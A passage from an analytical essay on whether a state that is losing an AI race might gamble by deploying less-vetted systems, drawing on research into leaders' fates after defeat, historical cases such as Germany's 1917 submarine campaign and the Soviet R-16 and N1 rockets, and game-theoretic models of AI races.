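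In the invented example above, a safe exile would resemble the elected leader's retirement, with a loss of 4 instead of 10. If the leader of a mixed regime could rely on it, settling would be better than fighting on. Without it, the leader again has a reason to gamble. Krcmaric points out that the threat of losing safe exile should also deter atrocities, so the policy may save lives in one country while prolonging a war in another.

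A leader with a powerful ally abroad can still find refuge, but then depends on that ally staying in power and keeping its word. Krcmaric named Bashar al-Assad of Syria among the rulers who preferred to cling to power, and Assad did so until rebels reached Damascus in December 2024, when he fled to Russia.

### Would losing an AI race cost a leader their office?

No leader has yet lost office for losing an AI race, so the only way to judge the danger to leaders is to ask whether the conditions that make military defeat dangerous for them would be present. Several of those conditions would be missing, at least at first.

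A lost war usually ends on a clear date, and Goemans's model assumes that the effect of defeat is strongest in the first year and then fades. The eightfold increase in hazard falls to about threefold in the second year and one and a half times in the fifth. A state losing an AI race has no surrender to mark its defeat. Its systems might be six months behind one year and twelve months behind the next, while officials argue over which measure counts. Without a moment when everyone can see that the leader has failed, plotters would find it harder to trust that others will join them. The army would not have performed badly either, so officers would have no immediate reason to fear for their careers.

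Losing an AI race without a fight would be closer to losing a crisis than losing a war. In Goemans's estimates, a leader of a mixed regime who starts and loses a crisis is only 4 percentage points more likely to suffer irregular removal within five years than one who stays at peace. For a lost war, the difference is 29 points. The crisis figure understates the effect of defeat, because starting a confrontation seems to protect leaders and offsets much of the damage from losing it. Defeat in a crisis by itself multiplied the hazard by about 2.4, which is still far below the figure for war.

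Losing could become much more dangerous for the trailing state's leader later. If the leading state used its advantage to demand territory or dictate policy, that leader would suffer an ordinary humiliation, at a definite time and with someone to blame. The leading state might also try to depose them directly, though this would probably be much harder against a nuclear-armed country, based on Fearon's argument. But these things might happen years after the decision to deploy a less-vetted system, when someone else might be in office. Goemans estimates, though very imprecisely, that about nine in ten leaders of parliamentary democracies leave by regular means within five years. Such a leader could accept second place and leave the consequences to a successor, while a dictator who expects to rule for another twenty years would have to deal with them personally.

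Leaders can also lose office because of economic decline. In Goemans's data, weak growth raised the risk of both regular exit and irregular removal. But a state can lose an AI race while its economy grows, if the leading state's economy grows faster. People notice lost jobs and rising prices more easily than a gap with a foreign country, so a relative decline might do a leader little harm until it affected daily life.

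Blame for losing an AI race would be hard to assign. Croco's definition of culpability starts with whoever was in charge when the war began, but nobody can say exactly when an AI race began. A leader could blame companies or foreign restrictions on computer chips, or could dismiss the minister responsible for technology. These excuses would be weaker if the leader had taken personal charge of the effort or promised to win, and a promise would also let opponents call second place a defeat. A leader who never called it a race could more easily come second without drawing attention.

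Leaders would therefore have the most to fear if they ran a mixed or transitional regime, had publicly promised to win, had a record that ruled out safe exile, and faced a leading state willing to use its advantage soon. They would be in more danger still if they had seized power, since Goemans found that leaders who do so are also more likely to lose it by force.

An entrenched dictator could lose the race without losing office. The threat would come mainly from abroad, and only if the leading state could turn better AI into real power over the country. An elected leader would be more likely to lose office but would probably retire safely, and so would have less to lose personally. That may not make them less tempted to gamble, because an elected leader who expects to lose office anyway has little political reason to avoid a failed deployment, unless the failure could also put their life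 in danger.

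## Have losing states taken such gambles before?

In January 1917 Germany's leaders, who expected to lose the First World War, approved a submarine campaign that they thought would bring the United States in against them. Goemans and Fey built their case study on this decision, one of the best-documented examples of a losing government risking a worse defeat. Whether it and other famous cases were gambles for resurrection depends on whether the state was behind, whether its leader feared personal ruin, whether the people deciding knew the danger, and whether they had a safer option.

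### Germany's choice in January 1917

Under the rules of the time, a submarine had to surface, warn a merchant ship and let the crew reach safety before sinking it. Surfacing exposed the submarine to gunfire and ramming, and Britain added to the danger by disguising armed ships as harmless ones. Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking ships around Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. Germany had tried it in 1915 and again in 1916, and had backed down both times under pressure from neutral countries, above all the United States.

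By the end of 1916 German leaders believed that a longer war would favour their enemies, who had more men, money and materials. The British blockade was also keeping food out of Germany. General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that "if the war lasted our defeat seemed inevitable".

Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the German naval staff, promised in the memorandum *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* that an unrestricted submarine campaign would make Britain ask for peace within five months if it began by 1 February. He calculated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping kept Britain supplied. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months, and to frighten away 1.2 million of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping. Britain would therefore lose 4.2 million tons, or 39% of the total, compared with about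 18% if the submarines kept to the old rules. He set the February deadline because the 1916 harvest had been poor around the world and he wanted the campaign to succeed before a new harvest could help Britain.

The planners forecast the sinkings accurately but did not foresee how Britain would respond. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, gives an average of about 630,000 tons a month for the first four months and 506,000 for the next two. In Britain, bakers mixed other flours with wheat, farmers ploughed up grassland, and the government gave grain cargoes priority, since four ships a day could carry all the grain the country needed. The German navy had dismissed convoys as easy targets, but only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost.

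Germany's leaders foresaw the American response. Their ambassador in Washington had warned them repeatedly, and Karl Helfferich, the interior minister, had said in August 1916 that he saw "nothing but catastrophe" in using the weapon then. On 8 January, the day before the decision, Hindenburg told his fellow commanders, "We count upon war with America". They hoped to win before American forces could affect the outcome, and Ludendorff expected only five or six American divisions in the first year. The Kaiser approved the campaign on 9 January, and the United States declared war in April.

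Germany's rulers also feared a disappointing peace. Goemans and Fey argue that a settlement that brought only higher taxes would have threatened the monarchy and the landowners and industrialists around it. The Socialists were already the largest party in parliament, and the ruling groups refused to satisfy them with political reform. They planned instead to reward the population with conquered land and make the defeated countries pay for the war, which required victory. Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign minister, said in early January that he would be the first to reject the submarine campaign if someone could show him another way to "a reasonable peace". Britain's leaders were more willing to share power, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate.

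Britain might have averted the campaign by offering easier terms. Instead, on 19 December 1916 David Lloyd George, the new prime minister, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". The guarantees included removing Prussia's military caste, so Germany's rulers would have had to give up the power they were fighting to keep. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse, and nine days later the cabinet learned that Germany would probably resume unrestricted submarine warfare from March. But the head of the British army was confident of eventual victory, which gave Lloyd George little reason to make concessions for an early peace.

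### Did Germany's leaders believe the navy?

Historians disagree about why Germany took the risk. In *Germany's 'last card'*, Stibbe (2009) lists explanations that include the government's submission to the army, industry's desire for conquest, revenge for the blockade and a wish to lift morale during a hungry winter.

They also differ on how far the decision-makers trusted the navy's figures. If the decision-makers trusted the figures completely, they were mistaken rather than gambling. Herwig emphasises the figures' influence. The navy had recruited economists, bankers and grain merchants to produce them, and even opponents of the campaign argued about tonnage and wheat. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the campaign. At the decisive meeting he called the submarines Germany's "last card", but he also rated their chances as "downright favorable".

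Goemans and Fey give more weight to private doubts. In early 1917 Ludendorff said that, despite the navy's promises, he did not expect to bring England to its knees. He hoped only that a shortage of shipping would make it ready for "a sensible peace". When Bethmann asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the navy asked what position he expected to be in by autumn without the submarines. The navy was arguing for taking a chance without showing that its forecast was sound.

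The participants' memoirs, which appear in Gay's *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, suggest that they partly believed the navy. Ludendorff wrote that he had privately allowed twelve months instead of five, which would still have been soon enough to beat the Americans. Hindenburg thought the estimate favourable enough to justify the risk, while Bethmann maintained that nobody could prove either success or failure in advance. All three wrote after the defeat and had good reason to avoid looking gullible, so they may have exaggerated their doubts. But Ludendorff's remark from early 1917 supports their accounts. They probably discounted the forecast without dismissing it, and they knew that failure could leave Germany worse off than the defeat they already expected.

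Even so, the campaign may have been a reasonable choice for the country. In *A Strategic Analysis of Germany's 1917 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Campaign*, a US Naval War College paper, Greenwood (2021) calls it Germany's best military option. In April 1917 the submarines sank about 860,000 tons of shipping, and both the British and German high commands expected that Britain could not fight past October. If Greenwood is right, a leader who cared only about the nation might have made the same choice. The historian David Stevenson argues instead that without the campaign the United States would have stayed out, Russia would have collapsed anyway, and Britain and France would have had to accept very poor terms. But when Germany's leaders made the decision in January, they did not know that the tsar would fall in March.

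### Alternatives to the submarine campaign

Germany could have kept sinking ships under the old rules, as it had in December 1916, when it sank 416,000 tons. On the morning of the decision, Helfferich telegraphed Bethmann to urge a delay of a few weeks. He calculated that if Americans ate a tenth less grain, they could free 1.7 million tons for Britain, enough for three months. Even if the submarines sank half of it, the rest would help greatly. A campaign meant to starve Britain might therefore leave it with more grain, because the United States would make sacrifices for Britain as an ally that it wouldn't make while Britain was only a customer.

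Germany could also have pursued peace talks through the American president, Woodrow Wilson. With Germany's encouragement, Wilson had asked both sides in December to state their terms. A German parliamentary committee investigated the affair in 1920, and Gay reprints its report. Six of the seven members concluded that there was a real opportunity for talks, partly because Britain was running short of American credit. They found that those at the 9 January meeting had ignored Wilson's effort, although Ludendorff remembered Bethmann saying there that he saw no hope in it. Wilson renewed his offer on 26 January, but by then some submarines had left port and Bethmann was told that they could not be recalled.

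The committee had the benefit of hindsight, and the Allies' harsh replies suggest that the talks might well have failed. Germany could still have waited a few weeks to find out, but the navy's deadline of 1 February made waiting look like giving up the last chance of victory.

### Who had something to lose?

It is harder to say who feared personal ruin, because the people who made the decision had different things to lose. Goemans and Fey have good evidence that the ruling class feared revolution, but their case is weaker for Hindenburg and Ludendorff as individuals, since both were enormously popular. Bethmann faced a more immediate threat, because the commanders had agreed on 8 January to have him replaced if he resisted. He gave way, but lost office that July anyway.

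Bethmann also found the gamble harder to refuse because the public had been misled about the size of the submarine fleet. In 1916 some people believed that Germany had 300 or more submarines, when on average it had 58. He could not correct them without telling the enemy how weak the fleet was. In October the Centre party, which held the balance in parliament, promised to support the campaign whenever Hindenburg and Ludendorff asked for it.

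The timing fits the theory less well. At the end of August 1916, Romania had just joined the Allies and Germany's position was critical, yet Hindenburg and Ludendorff asked to delay the campaign. They feared that neighbouring neutral countries might also enter the war, and they had no troops to spare. They supported the campaign only after defeating Romania. A losing side may need some strength in reserve before it can gamble, because it has to survive long enough for the gamble to work.

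When its submarines failed to win the war, Germany tried again with a great offensive in spring 1918, which used up its best troops. German History in Documents and Images' *The Third Supreme Army Command and German War Aims* (1918) explains that Germany's rulers did not seek a compromise, because they came from the classes that would have lost power and privilege under one.

### The R-16 missile

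The Soviet R-16 disaster of October 1960 is a famous example of haste with untested technology, but it fits the theory poorly. The R-16 was an intercontinental missile meant as a response to the American Atlas. Despite Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasts, the Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach the United States, and the R-16 was expected to be much quicker to prepare for launch than those.

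RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from documents and witnesses' accounts. The first rocket reached the launch site with many technical problems unsolved. Once the crew had fuelled it on 23 October, everyone who wasn't needed should have left, but about 150 people stayed, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, and Mikhail Yangel, the chief designer. The officers responsible for safety felt unable to enforce the rules on Nedelin, their commander.

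The rocket was leaking fuel, but the managers judged the leak acceptable. Then a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of seals, leaving the crew two days at most to launch. They had no procedure for draining the tanks, and draining them would have made the rocket unusable. The commander of the launch site said his team proposed draining them anyway but was overruled. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, the commission in charge went ahead with a riskier repair.

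The next day Nedelin sat in a chair within 20 metres of the rocket while the crew carried out several tests at once. They had already powered up the batteries and opened the second stage's seals when someone found a switch in the wrong position. Resetting it started the second-stage engine, which burned through the full tank below. The explosion and fire killed at least 92 people, including Nedelin. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with colleagues, two of whom hoped to talk him into a delay.

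The Soviet Union wanted the missile to compete with the United States, but the rush to launch it that month had domestic causes. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* cites the rocket designer Boris Chertok, who wrote that the project was ahead of schedule, with a first launch due in July 1961. Nedelin moved the launch forward to come before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. Witnesses said the Kremlin called him at least twice on the day of the accident to ask when the missile would fly. Yangel also wanted to impress Khrushchev, whose favour he had recently won from a rival designer, Sergei Korolev.

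Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone expected ruin if the launch slipped to December, so waiting was easy and much safer. The people in charge knew about the leak and the faulty wiring, but Nedelin would probably not have sat beside the rocket if he had understood how likely it was to explode. The investigators blamed overconfidence, which makes the decision to go ahead closer to a mistake than to a gamble.

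### The N1 Moon rocket

The Soviet Union was clearly behind when it built the N1, the giant rocket meant to take cosmonauts to the Moon. It committed to a landing only in 1964, three years after the United States. Rivalry at home made the work harder. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, a NASA history of the Soviet space programme, describes how Korolev fell out with the country's leading rocket engine designer, Valentin Glushko, over propellants. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer who was new to large rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were less powerful than those of the American Saturn V, and the N1's first stage needed thirty of them.

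The Americans fired the Saturn V's complete first stage on the ground before launching it, but the builders of this rocket never did. Each of its engines could be fired only once, so they tested a sample from each batch and launched the rest untested. Korolev's head of testing, Leonid Voskresensky, wanted a stand for firing the whole stage, but Korolev refused because the programme lacked the money and time to build one. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed before the first stage had finished burning, and the second destroyed its launch pad. The rockets carried no crew, and nobody was killed.

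The engineers therefore knew the danger and had a safer, slower option. But the race was only one reason for rejecting it, along with a tight budget and a late start. The last two launches came after Americans had walked on the Moon, when skipping a test could no longer win the race. The designers risked their careers and a great deal of public money, but none of them faced anything like the fate of a deposed ruler if they came second.

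### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

The American atomic bomb project began with the fear of being behind. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugee physicists warned that Germany might build a bomb first. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could set off a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it.

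Arthur Compton, who supervised part of the project, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. If he meant it, he would have refused this gamble even while believing that Germany was ahead. The project continued because the calculations were reassuring, although some uncertainty remained. In a 1946 report, after the bomb had been used, Teller and two colleagues found no reasonable way for the reaction to spread but still recommended further work.

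The United States started its atomic bomb project because it feared losing the race to Germany. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project continued anyway, but the United States was no longer behind when it tested the bomb in July, so the test wasn't a gamble for resurrection.

### The nerve agents Germany never used

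By the winter of 1944–45 Adolf Hitler had almost nothing left to lose. Germany was being defeated, the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, and he could expect to be executed. Germany had produced thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes, and the Allies had no weapon to match it. Hitler never used it, even though some senior Nazis wanted to.

Historians mainly point to fear of retaliation to explain why Germany did not use its nerve agents. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist and industrialist, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. The Allies could not, but they had large stocks of mustard gas and enough aircraft to drop it on German cities. German commanders also doubted that gas would help an army that was retreating and still relied heavily on horses. Some writers add that Hitler had been gassed in 1918, though it is hard to know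 how much that mattered.

Concern for the German people is a less likely explanation, since in March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's infrastructure. He was still willing to gamble when he saw a way to recover. In December 1944 he committed some of his last reserves to an offensive in the Ardennes, hoping to split the Western Allies. Nerve agents probably didn't seem to offer a way to recover. His false belief about what the Allies had also made the weapon look less useful than it was, which shows that overestimating a rival can restrain a desperate leader as well as provoke one.

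### The Soviet retreat of the late 1980s

When Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985, the economy was stagnating and the country was well behind the West in computing. At first he allowed the war in Afghanistan to intensify, but after that he mostly chose to settle. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the United States to eliminate a class of missiles, and in 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops. The following year he completed the withdrawal from Afghanistan and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

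Gorbachev knew that his country was behind, but retreat did not seem to threaten him personally. Nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union from invasion, he faced no competitive election, and he expected reform to make the country stronger. Escalation would have been dangerous and expensive, while a settlement freed money for the reforms. He did not foresee that he would lose office, so his restraint is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had.

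Some of Gorbachev's senior colleagues did foresee their own losses. In August 1991, the day before a treaty that would have moved power away from Moscow was due to be signed, they attempted a coup. It collapsed within three days and hastened the end of the state they were trying to save. The coup looks much more like a gamble for resurrection than anything Gorbachev did in foreign policy, and they directed it at their own government.

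### How much can famous cases show?

| Case | Was the state behind? | Did the leader fear ruin? | Was the danger known? | Was there a safer option? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1917 | Yes | The ruling class did | Yes | Probably | Gambled |
| R-16, 1960 | Yes, in missiles | No sign of it | Partly | Yes | Rushed |
| N1, 1969–72 | Yes | Only for careers | Yes | Yes, but slower | Rushed |
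| Atomic test, 1945 | No longer | No | Yes, but judged remote | Yes | Went ahead |
| Nerve agents, 1944–45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, not using them | Held back |
| Soviet Union, late 1980s | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Settled |

Germany in 1917 is the only one of these cases that comes close to a gamble for resurrection. The two rockets show that an anniversary or a tight budget can produce the same haste as desperation, so if a trailing state rushed an AI system into use, outsiders could not be sure that its leader was desperate.

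These cases can't show how often losing states gamble, because they are all famous. Goemans and Fey say they deliberately picked a gamble that arguably changed the course of history. Governments that quietly accept a poor settlement or decide to wait attract less attention. Far more people know about Germany's decision of January 1917 than about the meeting the previous August, when the same two generals rejected the submarine campaign.

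Secrecy can hide reckless decisions too. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the official press did not reveal what had happened until 1989. If the missile had flown, the public would probably have heard only of a successful launch, and the leak and the broken safety rules might never have come out.

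## When does the trailing side take more risk in models of an AI race?

Among mathematical models of an AI race, the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed* comes closest to a gamble for resurrection. In it, the trailing state takes more risk than its rival if it badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning with a technology it doesn't yet understand. In some other models, the danger is greatest when the two sides are level, and in others the trailing side hurries without endangering anyone. Most of these differences come from assumptions about how a side wins the race and whose system can cause a disaster.

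### Deploy now or learn first

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states competing to be the first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every round, each state either waits or deploys. A state that deploys chooses how powerful a version to use, up to its knowledge level. At the end of the round, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

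The most powerful version of the technology that a state can build is more likely to win but carries a high risk of disaster, δ₀. A version one level below carries a lower risk, δ₁, because the state understands it better. A state at level 2 can choose between a level-2 version and a level-1 version. A state at level 1 can build only a version it barely understands, so it has to accept the high risk or wait. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

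An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or simply fail. If it simply fails, the race goes on. If both states deploy in the same round, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random.

Winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, whichever one causes it. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. If *e* is 0.2, a state regards its rival's victory as one-fifth as bad as a disaster. Enmity might be close to 0 between allies and close to 1 between states that expect to be conquered if they lose.

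### A one-step version

In a simplified version with a single decision, the trailing state chooses whether to deploy or wait. Waiting means certain loss. If the state deploys, it wins with probability *p*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses anyway.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | −*e* |
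| Deploy | *p* | 1 − *p* − *d* | *d* | −*d* − (1 − *p* − *d*)*e* |

Deploying is better when −*d* − (1 − *p* − *d*)*e* is greater than −*e*. Adding *e* to both sides leaves (*p* + *d*)*e* − *d* > 0, so the condition is

*e* > *d*/(*p* + *d*)

If deploying carries a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, a state does better to deploy than to wait only when *e* exceeds one-third. A state with an *e* of 0.5 expects −0.45 from deploying and −0.50 from waiting, so it deploys. If *e* is only 0.2, it expects −0.24 from deploying and −0.20 from waiting, so it waits.

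The right-hand side of the inequality is the share of disasters among the attempts that change anything. A failed attempt leaves the state where it was, so only the ratio of *d* to *p* matters. A 2% chance of winning with a 1% chance of disaster gives the same threshold of one-third. A small chance of winning therefore doesn't deter a state that is otherwise sure to lose, unless it is small compared with the chance of disaster.

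Falling further behind would probably reduce the chance of winning without making the system any safer. If the chance of disaster stays at 10%, the threshold changes as follows:

| Chance of winning | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy if *e* is above | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

A state with an *e* of 0.6 would gamble with a 10% chance of winning but not with a 5% chance. The most dangerous trailing state is therefore one that is close enough to have a meaningful chance of winning. The calculation treats the state as a single decision-maker, though its leader may put a different value on *e* than the nation would.

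### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

Proposition 2 of *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares two starting positions: a gap, where one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and a tie, where both are at level 2. The result depends on *e* times the chance that an attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, in victory or disaster. For the trailing state, that chance is the *p* + *d* from the one-step version.

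| *e* × (*p* + *d*) | What happens | Which is more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2δ₁ | Both states wait until one has mastered the technology | Neither, as there is no risk |
| Between 2δ₁ and a threshold τ | A trailing state waits, but tied states deploy the version they understand better | The tie |
| Above τ | A trailing state deploys the version it barely understands, while tied states still use the safer one | The gap |

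The value of τ depends on the other settings. A gap is more dangerous than a tie only when enmity and the trailing side's chance of success are both high. If either is too low, the trailing state waits, however high the other is.

A tie can be safer because a state that catches up also learns to use the earlier technology more safely. In one illustration, a state runs an 11% risk of disaster each time it deploys the newest version it can build, and a 1% risk if it deploys the version one level below. Two states at level 2 can both use level-1 technology at a 1% risk. A state still at level 1 has to accept an 11% risk to use technology of the same power.

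These settings can also be used to check the one-step inequality against the full model. Suppose that a level-1 attempt has a 14% chance of ending the race, which for the trailing state means a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. By the inequality, the trailing state should deploy if *e* is above 0.79. In the full model, if neither state expects to learn anything more and the leading state is using its safer version, the threshold is 0.77. It is slightly lower because the leading state might cause a disaster while the trailing state waits. Either way, a rational state might accept an attempt almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win, but only if it considers defeat more than three-quarters as bad as the disaster.

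If the leading state expects a reckless attempt from its rival, it may take more risk itself, because using its most powerful version at once could end the race before the rival causes a disaster. The proposition may also understate the danger, because some settings allow several stable patterns of behaviour and it covers only the least dangerous one.

The proof covers cases where the safer version carries little risk, the newer version carries moderate risk, and states learn either slowly or quickly. Numerical calculations suggest that the result holds more widely. A desperate trailing state still gambles when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, so the gamble doesn't depend on passing part of the damage to someone else, as the insolvent bank's gamble did. Making the newer version safer can backfire, because states may then use it more boldly.

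### Models in which close races are the most dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team in their model has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each payoff is 1 higher than before, so a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

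Suppose each team knows how capable the other is, and one is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the team in front chooses safety *s*, the other can just overtake it by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning like that would be worth *s* − Δ, while letting the rival win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*

The team in front chooses exactly this level, because any more care would tempt the other team to overtake it. With an *e* of 0.5, the team in front has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster if the gap is 0.4, but only a 20% chance if the gap is 0.1. Once the gap is as large as *e*, it can choose complete safety.

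In Armstrong and colleagues' model, falling behind still makes a team more reckless than its rival. With a gap of 0.1, the trailing team would run its project with only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. But the more capable team always wins, and only the winner's AI can do harm, so the trailing team's recklessness matters only because the leading team, afraid of losing, takes more risk in response.

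The pattern changes if each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams, suspecting they are behind, then choose less safety. With two teams and an *e* of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 accepts an 80% risk of disaster, and one with a capability of 1.2 accepts 20%. But a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, so the winner is dangerous mainly when both teams are weak.

The teams could be companies or countries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to companies. If every company promises to give away part of any enormous profits, losing matters less. This has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

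Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, turn the teams into states and let the weaker one win by luck. Their model includes a measure of decisiveness, *m*, which sets how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A state that trails by a performance gap of *k* wins with probability

1 / [1 + exp(*mk*)]

When *m* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. As *m* grows, the stronger side becomes certain to win, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

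The formula also shows how much a trailing state could gain by cutting safety. Suppose it trails by 0.20 and can narrow the gap to 0.05 by giving up some precautions, while its rival changes nothing.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with full precautions | 45% | 27% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Chance of winning with fewer precautions | 49% | 44% | 38% | 27% | 8% |
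| Gain, in percentage points | 4 | 17 | 26 | 25 | 8 |

Cutting safety helps the trailing state little when the outcome is almost entirely luck or when the stronger side is nearly certain to win. The trailing state is most tempted to cut safety between these extremes, where its remaining disadvantage is small enough for luck to overcome.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states compete less when they learn that the gap between them is large, because cutting safety wouldn't change the result. When they learn that it is small, both cut safety sharply. For most values of *m*, the risk of disaster rises with decisiveness. In one example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy until *m* reaches about 6, after which secrecy is safer.

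They illustrate this with past races. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but knew they were far behind and stayed out of the race, whereas North Korea, which had stronger enmity towards its rivals, entered it. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The missile race shows that a false belief about being behind can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about desperate gambles, because the United States was rich enough to expand its forces quickly and did not face imminent defeat.

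In both this model and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state far behind therefore has little reason to race, but the two models differ on ties. With high decisiveness, two level states are in the worst position, because a tiny cut in safety can win everything. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a level state that chooses the safer version still has a fair chance of winning, so it can be careful. When Emery-Xu and colleagues lower decisiveness, level states become more careful in their model too.

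### Racing against a state that pauses

A newer model includes a situation in which only the trailing state races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause work on it, where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a risk it would avoid if it won after pausing to make the system safe.

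Their formulas make it possible to work out who races at each level of enmity. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike. By racing while its rival pauses, the trailing state raises its own chance from 12% to 38%, as in the middle column of the last table. The model uses a different scale for the cost of a disaster, but on the 0-to-1 scale of enmity the results are:

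| Enmity | Leading state | Trailing state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.22 | Pauses | Pauses |
| 0.22 to 0.43 | Pauses | Races |
| Above 0.43 | Races | Races |

In the middle range, the leading state still has a 62% chance of winning after it pauses, and it would add to the danger by racing. The trailing state wins too rarely to be content with a pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It resembles the gamble in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, even though the losing side can never cause a disaster.

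The range narrows as the states draw closer and, with these settings, disappears once the trailing state would have about a 21% chance of winning if both behaved alike. The range grows as the gap widens. A trailing state that is hopelessly far behind still races against a paused rival if enmity is above about 0.19, while the leading state is so likely to win that it pauses at any level of enmity. Distance doesn't discourage the trailing state here, because racing has no downside for it unless it wins. Its chance of causing a disaster shrinks along with its chance of winning, so the ratio between them, which determined the result in the one-step version, hardly changes.

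A pause by the leading state therefore doesn't always calm the trailing one, since the pause may be what gives the trailing state a chance. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational actor but acknowledge that elections and other domestic contests could push its policy away from the national interest.

### When only the most advanced system is dangerous

The trailing side can also hurry without increasing the risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can develop AI at any speed from a pause to an all-out race. A safety threshold, which represents progress in AI safety, rises at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced company's capability exceeds the threshold, and it becomes more likely the further that capability rises above it. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

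They compare constant racing with a "pacing" strategy. Under pacing, the trailing company always races until it catches up. The leading company may pause to let safety and its rival catch up, and once the two are level, they can advance together as fast as the safety threshold rises. In one example, the leader starts exactly at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival starts at 0.10. The rival develops twice as fast and catches up when both reach 0.30, without any risk of disaster on the way.

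The trailing company has an incentive to race because a better system raises its profits and can't cause a disaster while its rival's system is more advanced. Its progress also shortens the leading company's wait. But pacing isn't guaranteed, because the leading company prefers to race on and keep its advantage if safety is too far behind.

Whether the companies can sustain this restraint depends on the danger of racing and on how much profit growth a company gives up by slowing down, either alone or together with its rival. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Safety advances at a fraction *g* of full racing speed. A company that slows to the speed of safety alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If both slow, each gives up (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. Fudenberg and Koh summarise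 the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with these two losses.

| Effective hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | Which strategies are stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two costs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle range, both companies would do better if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. If the leading company slows down while its rival plans to race forever, the leader gives up its advantage for a short period of safety. Restraint is also harder when companies can hide their best systems, since one can build a lead before the other notices.

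A trailing state's less-vetted system could be less advanced than its rival's and still be more dangerous, because nobody had found its faults. The model leaves out this danger, which is the main one for such a state. In the model, the companies choose how fast to develop but not how carefully to test, and the same safety threshold applies to both, so skipping tests would not change the risk.

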